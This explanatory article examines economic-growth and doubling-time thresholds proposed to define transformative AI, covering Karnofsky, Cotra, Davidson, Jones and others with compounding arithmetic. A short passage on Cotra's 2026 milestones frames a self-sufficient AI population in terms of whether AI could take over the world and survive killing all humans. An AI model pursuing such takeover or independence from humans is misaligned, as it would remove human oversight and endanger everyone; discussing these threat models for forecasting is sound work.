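# Growth-rate and doubling-time thresholds used to define transformative AI

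## Transformative AI, growth rates and doubling times

Transformative AI is AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A grantmaker first used the term to identify the AI systems that would matter most, and forecasters and economists now use it too. Nobody can directly observe whether a change is that large, so several writers have proposed thresholds for economic growth instead. Some are growth rates for the world economy, such as 20% or 30% a year, and others are doubling times, the number of years output takes to double. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, a pace at which it doubles in a little over 23 years.

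### Karnofsky's two definitions

Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave the definition that later proposals start from. Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority, and wanted to know how large the impact of such AI could be at the extreme. Karnofsky compared it with what he considered the most significant developments in history, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and defined transformative AI, "roughly and conceptually", as AI that precipitates a transition at least as significant as either of them.

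That left a great deal to judgment, as Karnofsky said, and a more detailed version followed. Under it, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- AI systems that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
- AI systems that could do, unaided and for about what it costs to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or over 50% of total world wages, or both.
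- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other technology built on AI that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

Neither version includes a growth figure. The only number, 50% of world wages, covers how much existing work AI systems could do and at what price. It doesn't measure how quickly firms would adopt the systems or how output would change when they did, so AI could meet the threshold in a year when the world economy grew by an ordinary 3%. Karnofsky thought that AI of this kind would probably be enough for a major economic transformation, but he didn't give a growth rate for it.

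The other two descriptions end with the same comparison to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so the long definition is vague in the same way as the short one. Karnofsky called the long definition "far from precise" and noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though anything that met the long one would quite likely meet the short one.

Some of the definition's breadth was deliberate, because Karnofsky wanted a less restrictive term than "artificial general intelligence" (a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can) or "superintelligence" (an intellect far beyond humans in virtually every domain). AI could be transformative if it sped up a few important sciences, even if it was poor at everything else. AI that made mass surveillance cheap might also qualify, depending on how events played out.

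### Why a number seemed useful

In a later note, Open Philanthropy reported that most people who came across Karnofsky's definition misunderstood the scale of change he had in mind. It guessed that they were influenced by popular talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually means a much smaller change. To show the intended scale, Open Philanthropy charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than any other in the record, including those around the Black Death, the two world wars, and the second and third industrial revolutions.

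In a footnote to the same note, Open Philanthropy said it did not necessarily expect the full impact of AI to appear within a few decades. It thought that developments in those decades might more or less lock the impact in, much as the industrial revolution's eventual effects may have been all but certain by 1810, before most of them had reached most of the world. Growth thresholds can therefore date such a change well after it happens, because they are met only once output responds.

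Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions of transformative AI and judged all of them somewhat ambiguous. Allan Dafoe's 2018 definition refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without specifying what counts as radical. Michael Horowitz placed transformative AI between a narrow task and superintelligence, which is a wide range. Karnofsky's definition and a similar one by Baobao Zhang and Dafoe were more specific, but left unclear what kind of change would be "comparable to the industrial revolution".

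Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed three levels of societal change and treated practical irreversibility as essential to all of them. These levels distinguish the possibilities better than a single word does, but forecasters still have no agreed way to check whether the world has reached a given level.

History makes economic growth a natural choice of threshold for transformative AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that scholars commonly see the industrial revolution as the start of the self-sustaining and accelerating growth that has continued to the present. If the industrial revolution changed how fast economies grow, a second event of the same size might also show up in growth rates.

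AI might also be transformative without speeding up economic growth. Nuclear weapons transformed war and international relations, yet few people would class them with electricity or the steam engine, which spread through the whole economy. An AI system that transformed surveillance as much as nuclear weapons transformed war could fit Karnofsky's definition without much changing the growth rate of world output. Growth thresholds are narrower than the idea they stand in for, partly because they have to be measurable.

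### World output and its recent growth

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. This value can rise just because prices rise, so economists remove inflation to get real output. The growth rate is the percentage by which real output rises in a year. For example, if the money value of output rises by 8% and prices rise by 4.7%, real output grows by 1.08 ÷ 1.047 − 1, or about 3.2%. All the growth thresholds here refer to real growth unless stated otherwise, because inflation alone could raise the money value of output by more than 30% a year without any increase in production.

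The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is the usual source for the recent rate of world growth, and it publishes two versions. One converts each country's output at market exchange rates. The other uses purchasing-power parity, meaning the rates at which the same basket of goods would cost the same everywhere. A haircut costs much less in India than in the United States, so India's economy looks larger under purchasing-power parity than at market exchange rates, and its growth counts for more in the world total.

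The choice makes a visible difference because poorer countries are growing faster. The July figures in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) have emerging and developing economies growing by 3.8% in 2026 and advanced economies by 1.7%. For the world as a whole they are:

| World real growth | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing-power weights | 3.5% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
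| Market-exchange-rate weights | 2.9% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

In October the IMF raised its headline growth forecast for 2026, which uses purchasing-power weights, to 3.1% and forecast 3.4% for 2027 (Nordqvist, 2026, *IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock*). The choice of method affects the estimated size of the world economy even more than it affects the growth rate. The April 2026 edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* puts world output in 2025 at about $118 trillion at market exchange rates and about $210 trillion at purchasing-power parity.

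A gap of about half a percentage point matters much more to a definition that multiplies the current rate by ten than it does in ordinary economic commentary. Ten times the July market-rate forecast for 2026 is 24% a year, while ten times the purchasing-power forecast is 30%. The choice of period also matters. The IMF gives an average of 3.7% for 2000–19, which would put the threshold at 37%. Single years are even worse as a base, since world growth at market rates was −3.0% in 2020 and 6.5% in 2021, as the pandemic struck and then eased. A threshold stated as a multiple is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the weights and years used for the base rate. A threshold stated as a plain percentage needs no base rate, but checking whether growth has reached it still requires a choice of weights.

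### Compounding and doubling times

Growth compounds: each year's percentage applies to an output that already includes the growth of earlier years. If output starts at Y and grows at a constant rate g (written as a decimal, so that 3% is 0.03), then after t years it is

Y × (1 + g)^t.

Output has doubled when (1 + g)^t = 2. Taking natural logarithms of both sides and solving for t gives the doubling time:

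**doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)**

At a constant annual growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years. For 3% growth, this is 0.6931 ÷ 0.02956, or 23.4 years. Solving for g gives the constant rate that doubles output in T years, g = 2^(1/T) − 1. A four-year doubling therefore requires growth of 18.9% a year.

| Constant growth per year | Doubling time in years | Output after ten years, as a multiple of the start |
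|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | 1.3 |
| 9.1% | 8 | 2.4 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 18.9% | 4 | 5.6 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| 41% | 2 | 31 |
| 100% | 1 | 1,024 |

The common shortcut of dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth rate estimates doubling time well at low rates but poorly at high ones. At 3% growth it gives 23.3 years, which is nearly right. At 100% it gives 0.7 years, when the true doubling time is one year.

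Annual growth rates that look close can produce very different outcomes. An economy that grows at 20% a year for a decade ends up about six times its original size, while one that grows at 30% ends up nearly fourteen times its original size. A threshold of "20–30%" therefore covers a wide range of outcomes. If growth is constant, a threshold of 20% a year is almost the same as a four-year doubling time.

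Readers can also confuse a tenfold increase in the growth rate with a tenfold increase in output. If annual growth rises from 3% to 30%, output still takes nearly nine years at the new rate to become ten times as large.

### Steady and accelerating growth

The formula assumes that the growth rate g is constant. Such growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same amount of time. In super-exponential growth, g rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

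If an economy with an output of 100 grows by 10% a year, its output reaches 161 after five years and doubles every 7.3 years. If growth instead starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points each year, output reaches 110, 132, 172, 240 and then 360 over the same five years. It first doubles after about three and a half years, and the next doubling takes less than two.

Both economies grow by 10% in the first year, so that year's data alone cannot distinguish them. Putting 10% into the formula gives the right doubling time for the first economy but more than twice the actual doubling time for the second. When growth accelerates, a threshold for the annual growth rate cannot be converted into a threshold for doubling time, or the reverse, without assumptions about how the growth rate changes over time.

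Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, while super-exponential growth bends upwards. When Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plotted average world output from 2000 BCE onwards on such a scale, the line steepened sharply at the industrial revolution, and growth thresholds are meant to detect a second steepening of this kind.

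### The proposals

The thresholds differ in size and purpose. Several of them define explosive growth, the abruptness of AI's arrival, or an economic singularity rather than transformative AI.

- **Ajeya Cotra (2020):** AI is transformative if it multiplies the world growth rate by about ten, to 20–30% a year.
- **Tom Davidson (2021):** "explosive growth" is growth of GWP above 30% a year.
- **Paul Christiano (2018):** the test is whether world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins. Christiano proposed it to separate a gradual arrival of powerful AI from an abrupt one.
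- **William Nordhaus (2021):** growth of 20% a year marks an "economic singularity", a point at which rapid improvements in computing and AI have sent economic growth sharply upwards.
- **Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal (2025):** AI is transformative if it produces a sustained rise in the growth of total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined, to at least three to five times its historical average. Another bar from economists stands at output growth of 15% a year.

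## Tenfold faster growth: Cotra's definition of 2020

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, added a growth rate to Karnofsky's idea. Her report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimated when developers would be able to afford the computing power to train a transformative system, so she had to define what counted as one. She released it that September with a short notice, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which warned that the report's estimates were still changing and that its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

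### From the Industrial Revolution to 20–30% a year

Cotra defined transformative AI as software, either one program or a collection, with "at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory" as the Industrial Revolution. She then turned this into a number in three steps:

1. GWP grew by roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 and roughly 1% a year after 1850, so growth became about ten times faster.
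2. By analogy, transformative AI would make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now.
3. The world economy now grows by 2–3% a year, so transformative AI would raise growth to 20–30% a year.

The range of 20–30% comes entirely from the third step. Cotra was unsure whether current growth was 2% or 3%, and she multiplied both figures by exactly ten. The range therefore reflects no uncertainty about the multiple, though readers can easily mistake it for a margin of error around the whole argument. With multiples from five to twenty, the same base rates would have given a range of 10–60%.

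In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Cotra described the threshold in terms of doubling times, saying that the economy now doubles about every 25 years and would double every 2.5 years with transformative AI. These doubling times imply slightly higher growth rates than her percentages. Doubling in 25 years takes growth of 2.8% a year, and doubling in 2.5 years takes 32%, a little more than ten times as much.

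Cotra also explained in that interview why she defined AI by its impact rather than its abilities. She wanted to identify what could make AI intensely good or bad for the world without first settling whether it would be one system or many, or whether it would have feelings. She accepted that this made the definition less concrete, and said she and her colleagues used more specific pictures of the technology when working on strategy.

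### Doubling within four years

Cotra inferred from her threshold that if developers build transformative AI in year Y, the world economy would more than double by year Y+4. The arithmetic is right, but only just at the lower end. Over four years, growth of 20% a year multiplies output by 1.2^4, or 2.07, and growth of 30% multiplies it by 1.3^4, or 2.86. If the base rate were 1.8% instead of 2%, tenfold faster growth would be 18% a year, and output after four years would be 1.94 times its starting level.

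The corollary also assumes that growth reaches its full rate at once. If growth is instead 5%, 10%, 15% and then 20% in the four years after the technology appears, the economy reaches the threshold rate in the fourth year but ends that year only 59% larger than when it started. Cotra seems to have had faster growth in mind. On AXRP she said that a transformative model dropped into the world of that time would double the economy "within a couple of years", with growth still accelerating afterwards. Doubling in two years requires growth of 41% a year.

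Daniel Kokotajlo used the corollary as a test in its own right two months after the report came out, in *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* (2020). Roodman had fitted a statistical model to the long history of world output and projected it forward. Kokotajlo looked in the median projection for a doubling that took about three years, and dated transformative AI to the start of that doubling. This method finds the year output takes off, which may be later than the year the technology first exists.

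Cotra called her standard very extreme. She said that even 6% annual growth is more than most economists consider plausible this century. She must have meant sustained growth, since world growth briefly passed 6% in the 2021 rebound. An economy growing steadily at 6% doubles in about 12 years. AI that tripled current growth, to 6–9% a year, would surprise most economists but still fall far short of Cotra's threshold.

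### The condition about profitable use

Under Cotra's definition, the software would cause the tenfold acceleration if people used it wherever doing so was profitable. In a 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she explained that developers might build such a system but use it for something else, such as gaining a military advantage, so the growth might never appear. She wanted to forecast when there would be AI systems capable of speeding up growth tenfold if their owners simply sold them in a free market.

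Transformative AI therefore arrives when the technology exists, not when economic statistics show faster growth. If a government took such a system for its armed forces and the rest of the economy kept growing at 3% a year, output would be 13% higher after four years, even though transformative AI had existed the whole time.

Unlike other growth thresholds, Cotra's definition does not delay the date of transformative AI until firms reorganise or regulators approve new products. It also separates disagreements about what AI can do from disagreements about what people will let it do. In the comments on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), one reader doubted that politicians, officials and voters would let AI take over management decisions. If they blocked such uses, growth would be slower, but AI would still become transformative in Cotra's sense on the same date, unless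 the rules also slowed AI development itself.

The drawback is that nobody can observe the growth that would have happened. Very fast growth driven by AI would confirm that the threshold had been met, but slow growth would not rule it out. If the world economy grows by 3% in some future year, transformative AI might not exist, or it might exist and its owners might be holding it back.

The condition also leaves open which laws are absent from Cotra's imagined free market. For example, a hospital might profit from an AI doctor only if the law allowed one. It also doesn't specify how long the imagined economy has to build the robots, factories and power stations that make more uses profitable. An AI system might be able to produce 20% growth after fifteen years of construction but not after two. The four-year corollary suggests that Cotra meant the shorter period.

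The Forecasting Research Institute needed a version that it could check. In 2022 it held a tournament on existential risk with 169 participants, including 80 "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a survey at the end defined transformative AI as any scenario in which real world output in a year exceeds 115% of the highest output in any full earlier year. The comparison with the earlier peak excludes recoveries. For example, if output falls by 10% and then rises by 20%, it does not count because it ends only 8% above its old peak.

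Anyone with the published figures could apply this rule, but it differs from Cotra's definition. Its threshold is 15% instead of 20–30%, it involves no hypothetical free market, and it doesn't require AI to cause the growth. The median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of a single year of 15% growth by 2070. The median for artificial general intelligence by the same year, meaning AI able to replace human labour cheaply or bring about a comparable transformation, was 13%, more than three times as high.

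Hadshar also put the superforecasters' estimates of computing costs, spending and efficiency into Cotra's model, which gave a probability of about 35% by 2070. Hadshar notes that most of the tournament's forecasters would probably have rejected the model's other assumptions. The two figures also measure different events, since Cotra's model estimates when developers could afford the computation for training, while the survey covered growth that statisticians would record. The survey answers themselves need some caution, because the superforecasters gave 15% growth a 3% chance by 2100, lower than their figure for 2070, even though a later deadline cannot make an event less likely.

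### How the multiple depends on the dates

The tenfold figure compares growth before 1700 with growth after 1850. World growth then rose further, to about 3% a year since 1900, and an increase from 0.1% to 3% is thirtyfold. In a February 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra also compared growth of perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC with 2% in the most advanced economies now. She said growth had multiplied by "maybe an order of magnitude, maybe two".

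A later starting date can make the increase in growth smaller. In the economist J. Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output, growth averages 0.10% a year from 1000 to 1500, which matches Cotra's figure, but 0.27% from 1500 to 1700. The rise from 0.27% to 1% is less than fourfold.

| Growth before | Growth after | Multiple | Threshold if growth is now 2–3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27% (1500–1700) | 1% (after 1850) | 3.7 | 7–11% |
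| 0.1% (before 1700) | 1% (after 1850) | 10 | 20–30% |
| 0.1% (3000 BC) | 2% (advanced economies now) | 20 | 40–60% |
| 0.1% (before 1700) | 3% (after 1900) | 30 | 60–90% |

There is a reasonable case for each row. The first is better for isolating what industry changed, because it compares industrial growth with growth in the centuries just before. But most of the world had not yet industrialised in the decades after 1850, so a world average of 1% understates the Industrial Revolution's eventual effect on growth. This favours the last row, whose threshold would have the world economy doubling every 13 to 18 months. The strongest argument for Cotra's tenfold threshold is probably that it is a round number between these two.

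The agricultural revolution, the other event in Karnofsky's definition, would not help set the multiple, because growth before farming was so close to zero that estimates of it could produce almost any figure.

The analogy also covers only the ratio of growth rates, not the size or speed of the increase. The Industrial Revolution added about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, while Cotra's threshold would add 18 to 27. The economist Benjamin Jones objects to any such use of growth-rate ratios. On Cotra's dates, the tenfold acceleration took about 150 years, but under her corollary the economy would double within four. An AI transition as slow as the Industrial Revolution would not reach 20–30% growth until the late 22nd century.

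### What anyone knows about growth before 1700

The size of the acceleration depends most on the growth rate before 1700, which is the figure historians know least about. If that rate was 0.05% a year instead of 0.1%, growth accelerated twentyfold instead of tenfold, though the two rates differ by only 0.05 percentage points.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined the evidence on early growth to test the hyperbolic growth hypothesis, which the economist Michael Kremer had put forward in 1993. It holds that from the beginnings of farming until the 20th century, the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy. Because faster growth also made the economy larger sooner, the trend would have reached infinite growth in the early 21st century if it had continued.

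Garfinkel found very little support for this hypothesis. He wrote that most of the data on growth before modern times were "extremely unreliable", and as far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC went back to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. He also looked at several archaeological datasets that he believed economists had not analysed before. The best-grounded evidence, if anything, weighed slightly against the hypothesis. Garfinkel was confident that growth had sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thought a one-off change explained the evidence at least as well as a long-running trend.

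Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who has proposed a growth test of his own, replied in the discussion of Garfinkel's review. He accepted that the population figures for AD 1 to 1500 were very noisy. Standard estimates put growth in that period well above growth in the preceding ten thousand years. But an error of a factor of 1.5 in the AD 1 population would be enough to matter, and he thought the real error could easily be larger.

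Cotra's 0.1% is an average over a long period, which reduces the effect of errors of this size. If output grew in line with population and the figure for AD 1 is wrong by a factor of 1.5, average annual growth over 1,500 years changes by ln 1.5 ÷ 1,500, or about 0.03 percentage points. The true rate would then be between about 0.07% and 0.13%, and the multiple between about 8 and 14. An error of a factor of two would widen the range for the multiple to about 7 to 19, and the range for the threshold to about 14% to 57% a year. Garfinkel's criticism therefore undermines the precise figure of ten but not the order of magnitude.

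Christiano still defended the idea that growth had accelerated continuously. He argued that removing the doubtful figures just left less evidence, so people should fall back on whichever explanation was more plausible to begin with. Garfinkel's alternative amounted to three periods of steady growth, for foraging, farming and industry. It needs more adjustable numbers than a single accelerating trend, so it should fit the data better, but Christiano thought it fitted the period since 1500 terribly. The data for that period are the most reliable, and growth was far faster at the end of it than at the start. He conceded that the slowdown of recent decades counted against continuous acceleration, but suspected that the popular impression of two sudden revolutions came from the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel was criticising.

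Another participant was only mildly persuaded by the argument about fewer adjustable numbers. To this person, specific events seemed to explain the big shifts in growth, and the stories they could tell about those events were more concrete than any about a smooth process. Christiano replied that with enough such stories, the process starts to look continuous again.

The dispute matters to Cotra's definition because the two sides disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution multiplied the growth rate by a definite amount. If growth jumped from one steady rate to another, dividing the later rate by the earlier one gives the size of the change. If growth had been rising all along, the result depends on how far apart the two dates are, and the Industrial Revolution is a stretch of the curve that historians have marked off. Cotra described both views in her interview with the Future of Life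 Institute. On the second view, she said, the Industrial Revolution was a period when acceleration ran unusually far above its trend, but it was "not massively special". Her tenfold figure fits the first view much better, though she did not say which one it relied on.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect little from AI tend to consider very old growth data too unreliable to use. They look instead at the past 100 to 150 years, when advanced economies grew by about 2% a year and the arrival of electricity, radio, television and computers did not measurably raise that rate. This is a reason to doubt that AI will reach Cotra's threshold, but it is not an objection to the threshold itself, and these sceptics also accept that the Industrial Revolution made growth much faster.

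### What the number did in the forecast

Cotra devised the growth figure for her forecast, but it had little effect on the result. Her model starts from estimates of how much computation the human brain performs, or how much evolution needed to produce the brain, and works out what it would cost to train an AI system on a similar scale. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, suspected in a 2022 guide to the report that Cotra would have used the same biological comparisons even if she had defined transformative AI somewhat differently.

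On AXRP, Cotra described a "virtual human" that could do a remote worker's job about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person. She judged that such a system would be enough to transform growth, then allowed for one that was somewhat less capable. She relied on judgment, not calculation, to link that system to growth of 20–30%. Her model does use a growth rate elsewhere, but it is an ordinary 3% a year, the rate at which she assumed spending on the largest training runs would eventually rise.

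Cotra could therefore keep the definition while changing her mind about what would satisfy it. In 2020 she thought a transformative model would probably have to do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By her *Two-year update*, she thought automating most of the work in machine-learning research and engineering would be enough. If human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made their field ten times faster would cut that to one year. Cotra called automating this work a lower bar for transformative AI, but two months later she still defined the term by a tenfold acceleration of growth.

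One reader of the update doubted that the lower bar would be enough, because AI research also needs computing power, and replacing the researchers would not supply more chips. The recent results that had most impressed forecasters came from fairly simple methods run on enormous amounts of computing power. If the reader is right, AI could automate most AI research and still fail the growth test, at least until the shortage of computing power eased.

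### Cotra's milestones since 2026

Cotra no longer uses a growth rate as her main milestone. In January 2026, she instead proposed "a completely self-sufficient AI population" in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits. This means AI systems, together with the chips, robots, factories and power supply they depend on, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if all humans suddenly died. Her professional interest was in whether AI could take over the world, and AI systems that killed everyone before reaching this point would destroy their own means of survival.

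The new milestone reverses the condition about profitable use by depending on actual deployment. If people still ran the power stations, the AI population would not be self-sufficient, even if AI systems were capable of running them. Cotra considered this dependence "a feature rather than a bug", because she expected AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they could. She doubted that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

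The test is still hypothetical, since nobody will remove all the humans to run it. But it concerns existing machines and factories, which inspectors could at least examine, whereas the 2020 definition depends on what would happen in a free market that may never exist. Cotra expected a period in which people still did a few jobs in the supply chain and it was unclear how replaceable they were.

Later in 2026, Planned Obsolescence carried a more detailed scheme. Cotra defined three stages of automation for any sector:

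- **Adequacy:** machines can keep the work going, however badly, without any people.
- **Parity:** removing the machines would slow progress more than removing the people would.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would increase productivity.

She applied these to both AI research and AI production (the industry that makes and powers the hardware), giving six milestones. None of them includes a rate of economic growth.

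Cotra still uses numbers in her definitions, however. Earlier in the year she had defined full automation of AI research as the point where the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff with its progress slowing by less than 25%. She called that threshold "pretty arbitrary" and warned that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

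## Thirty per cent a year: Davidson's explosive growth

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Tom Davidson, 2021) defines "explosive growth" as gross world product (GWP) growing by more than 30% a year, and examines how likely this is by 2100. Cotra's draft had given transformative AI about an 80% chance of arriving by then. Economists who project world output that far ahead mostly expect growth close to today's, so Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether they had grounds for ruling out Cotra's forecast. Davidson concluded that these economists did not.

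### What Davidson changed

Davidson's threshold of 30% a year is the top of Cotra's range. A world economy growing steadily by 25% a year would meet Cotra's definition but not Davidson's, even though it would be more than nine times its original size after a decade.

The larger change is that explosive growth requires the growth to actually happen. Davidson summarised Cotra's definition as AI that "drives" growth of about 20–30% a year, leaving out the condition about profitable use. One reason he gave for doubting explosive growth was that people might choose slow economic growth even if AI made much faster growth possible. In that case, AI would be transformative by Cotra's definition without causing explosive growth.

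This leaves a gap in the reasoning behind the project. Davidson wrote that strong evidence for 3% growth until 2100 would rule out explosive growth, and so rule out transformative AI. But ruling out explosive growth doesn't rule out transformative AI under Cotra's full definition, which AI can meet while growth stays slow. Davidson's evidence is about economic growth, which is only part of what Cotra was forecasting.

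AI is not part of Davidson's definition either. He gave a 2% chance that something else would drive explosive growth even if AI never became capable enough to do so. His examples were software copies of human minds and radical biotechnology.

Davidson uses a stricter definition in the appendix where he gives his probabilities. There, explosive growth means that output per person grows by more than 30% a year for over ten years. If the population were growing by 1% a year, total output would have to grow by more than 31%. Davidson uses this definition when he estimates a roughly 30% probability of explosive growth by 2100.

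### From 0.03% to 3%

Davidson used Roodman's long series of world output to show how growth had risen in the past:

| Annual growth of GWP | First exceeded | Time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 5000 BCE | – |
| 0.3% | 1400 | about 6,400 years |
| 3% | shortly after 1900 | about 500 years |

The second tenfold rise in the growth rate took far less time than the first, so Davidson said that a naive extrapolation would take growth from 3% to 30% within a few decades.

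Taken literally, the extrapolation has already failed. The second rise took about a thirteenth as long as the first. If the third had been shorter by the same factor, it would have taken about 40 years, and growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s.

Davidson attributes the failure to a feedback loop that broke around 1880. Until then, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Then families in richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose, so extra output made people richer instead of more numerous. Davidson argues that AI systems able to replace human workers could restore the loop. The next step in the sequence therefore depends on whether AI does what population growth once did, which cannot be inferred from the dates in the table.

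The table does not single out 30% as the next step either. Its rates come from dividing today's 3% by ten, twice. Dividing by five gives 0.12%, 0.6% and 3%, with 15% next. Dividing by a hundred gives 0.03% and 3%, with 300% next. Growth that accelerates over a long period passes through all these rates, and the choice of ten reflects our base-ten number system.

The early rates are also doubtful. Davidson accepted that growth might have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600, in which case the table contains one large acceleration instead of two. His dates do not quite agree, since he has growth passing 0.3% in 1400 in one note but describes 1750 in an appendix as a time when growth "had never been higher than 0.3%".

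The sequence is more useful for Davidson's main purpose, which was to answer people who dismiss 30% growth because no country has come near it. China's growth averaged 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, while it was catching up with richer countries. Davidson replied that growth of 0.3%, and later 3%, was also unprecedented when it first occurred. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks unprecedented growth is impossible, but it would work equally well for a threshold of 15% or 60%.

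### Where the figure came from

Davidson explains the 30% figure most clearly in a shorter companion post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). After noting that the world economy had grown by about 3% a year since 1900, he wrote, "Specifically, I ask whether growth could be ten times faster", and gave this as 30% a year.

Like Cotra, Davidson multiplied current growth by ten to get a round threshold of 30%. He argued at length that growth could get that high, but not that 30% was a better threshold than 20% or 50%.

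The companion post illustrates a tenfold acceleration with two examples. Electrification in Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950, and at ten times the speed it would have taken seven years. Going from the first commercial mobile phone in 1983 to 3.5 billion smartphone users in 2021 would have taken four years. These examples don't justify choosing tenfold as the figure, because at five times the speed electrification would have taken 14 years, which would also be extraordinary.

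Because of compounding, output doubles about nine times as fast at 30% annual growth as at 3%, rather than ten. Ten years of 3% growth raise output by 34%, so fitting that decade of growth into one year would require a rate of 34%. The difference hardly matters if 30% is a round number, but it would if anyone treated 30% as an exact threshold.

Davidson asked the economist Anton Korinek, who reviewed a draft, whether it made sense to frame the question around growth of at least 30%. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek replied, "growth in what?" GWP counts goods that people consume or invest in. Much of what AI systems use, such as energy and server maintenance, counts only as an intermediate step towards those goods.

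Korinek imagined humans and AIs on separate islands. The humans sell oil to the AIs and buy remarkable services from them, but those services make up a small part of what the humans consume. Output on the AI island nearly doubles every year, while output on the human island grows modestly. Statisticians who measured only the human economy might never see 30% growth, or even 10%. Korinek's objection therefore applies to any threshold for GWP, and he did not comment on the choice of 30%.

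Davidson's own probabilities are a better defence of the 30% threshold. He gave explosive growth a probability of about 30%, and gave only about 8% to growth that exceeds 5% for more than 20 years without becoming explosive. He evidently thought that growth that rose far above its present rate would probably keep rising past 30%. On that view, a threshold of 15% or 20% would pick out nearly the same futures. The choice matters much more to someone who expects shortages or regulation to hold growth at 10–15%.

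### Jones's objection to ratios

Benjamin Jones, another reviewer, accepted that growth had accelerated a great deal. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, he supported this with an argument from the economist Lant Pritchett. People need a minimum income to survive, and average income in the United States is now about 100 times that minimum. At 2% a year, income grows a hundredfold in about 233 years. If incomes had grown that fast for much longer, earlier generations would have been too poor to survive.

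Pritchett's argument shows that early growth must have been slow, but not how slow, and the ratio of current to early growth depends heavily on the early rate. If growth began at 0.3%, it has risen tenfold to 3%, and another tenfold rise would take it to 30%. If it began at 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning leads to 300%. If it began at zero, the proportional increase is infinite. Jones asked whether anyone would conclude from this that infinite growth was possible.

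The increase in percentage points depends much less on the starting rate. It is about three points for any starting rate in this range, so Jones thought history showed only that growth could rise by about that much.

| Starting rate | Rise to 3%, as a multiple | Next rate if the multiple repeats | Next rate if the same number of points is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 10 | 30% | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 30 | 90% | 5.9% |
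| 0.03% | 100 | 300% | 6.0% |
| 0% | infinite | no finite rate | 6.0% |

An additive threshold would therefore be about 6% a year. Davidson's 30% threshold requires growth to rise by 27 percentage points, nine times as much as it has risen in all of history.

In his reply, Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive and said this made him less inclined to rely on it. He still found it somewhat persuasive, and imagined two economists discussing the future in 1600. The first, who turned out to be right, says that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, so another tenfold rise is possible. The second answers that growth has been shown to rise by only about 0.3 percentage points, and that 3% growth sounds absurd because the economy would double in just 25 years.

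The example shows that an additive rule can fail badly, since it would have predicted growth of about 0.6%. But Davidson chose the date knowing what came next. If an economist had made the first argument in 1910, after growth had passed 3%, more than a century would have passed without another tenfold rise. Davidson claimed only that the precedent should stop people from dismissing 30% out of hand, and that claim is compatible with both dates.

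To keep the ratio from becoming infinite, he also suggested that the starting rate must be one that human societies sustained while world output doubled several times. This rule excludes zero, because output that does not grow never doubles. The rule is difficult to reconcile with Davidson's own account of history, in which growth accelerated fairly smoothly. He calculated that the growth rate had risen by about 40% on average each time output doubled, so it would nearly double by the time output had quadrupled. Under smooth acceleration, no single rate lasts long enough to serve as the base. The rule works better if history consists of long periods of steady growth with jumps between them, but then there are very few jumps from which to estimate the size of the next.

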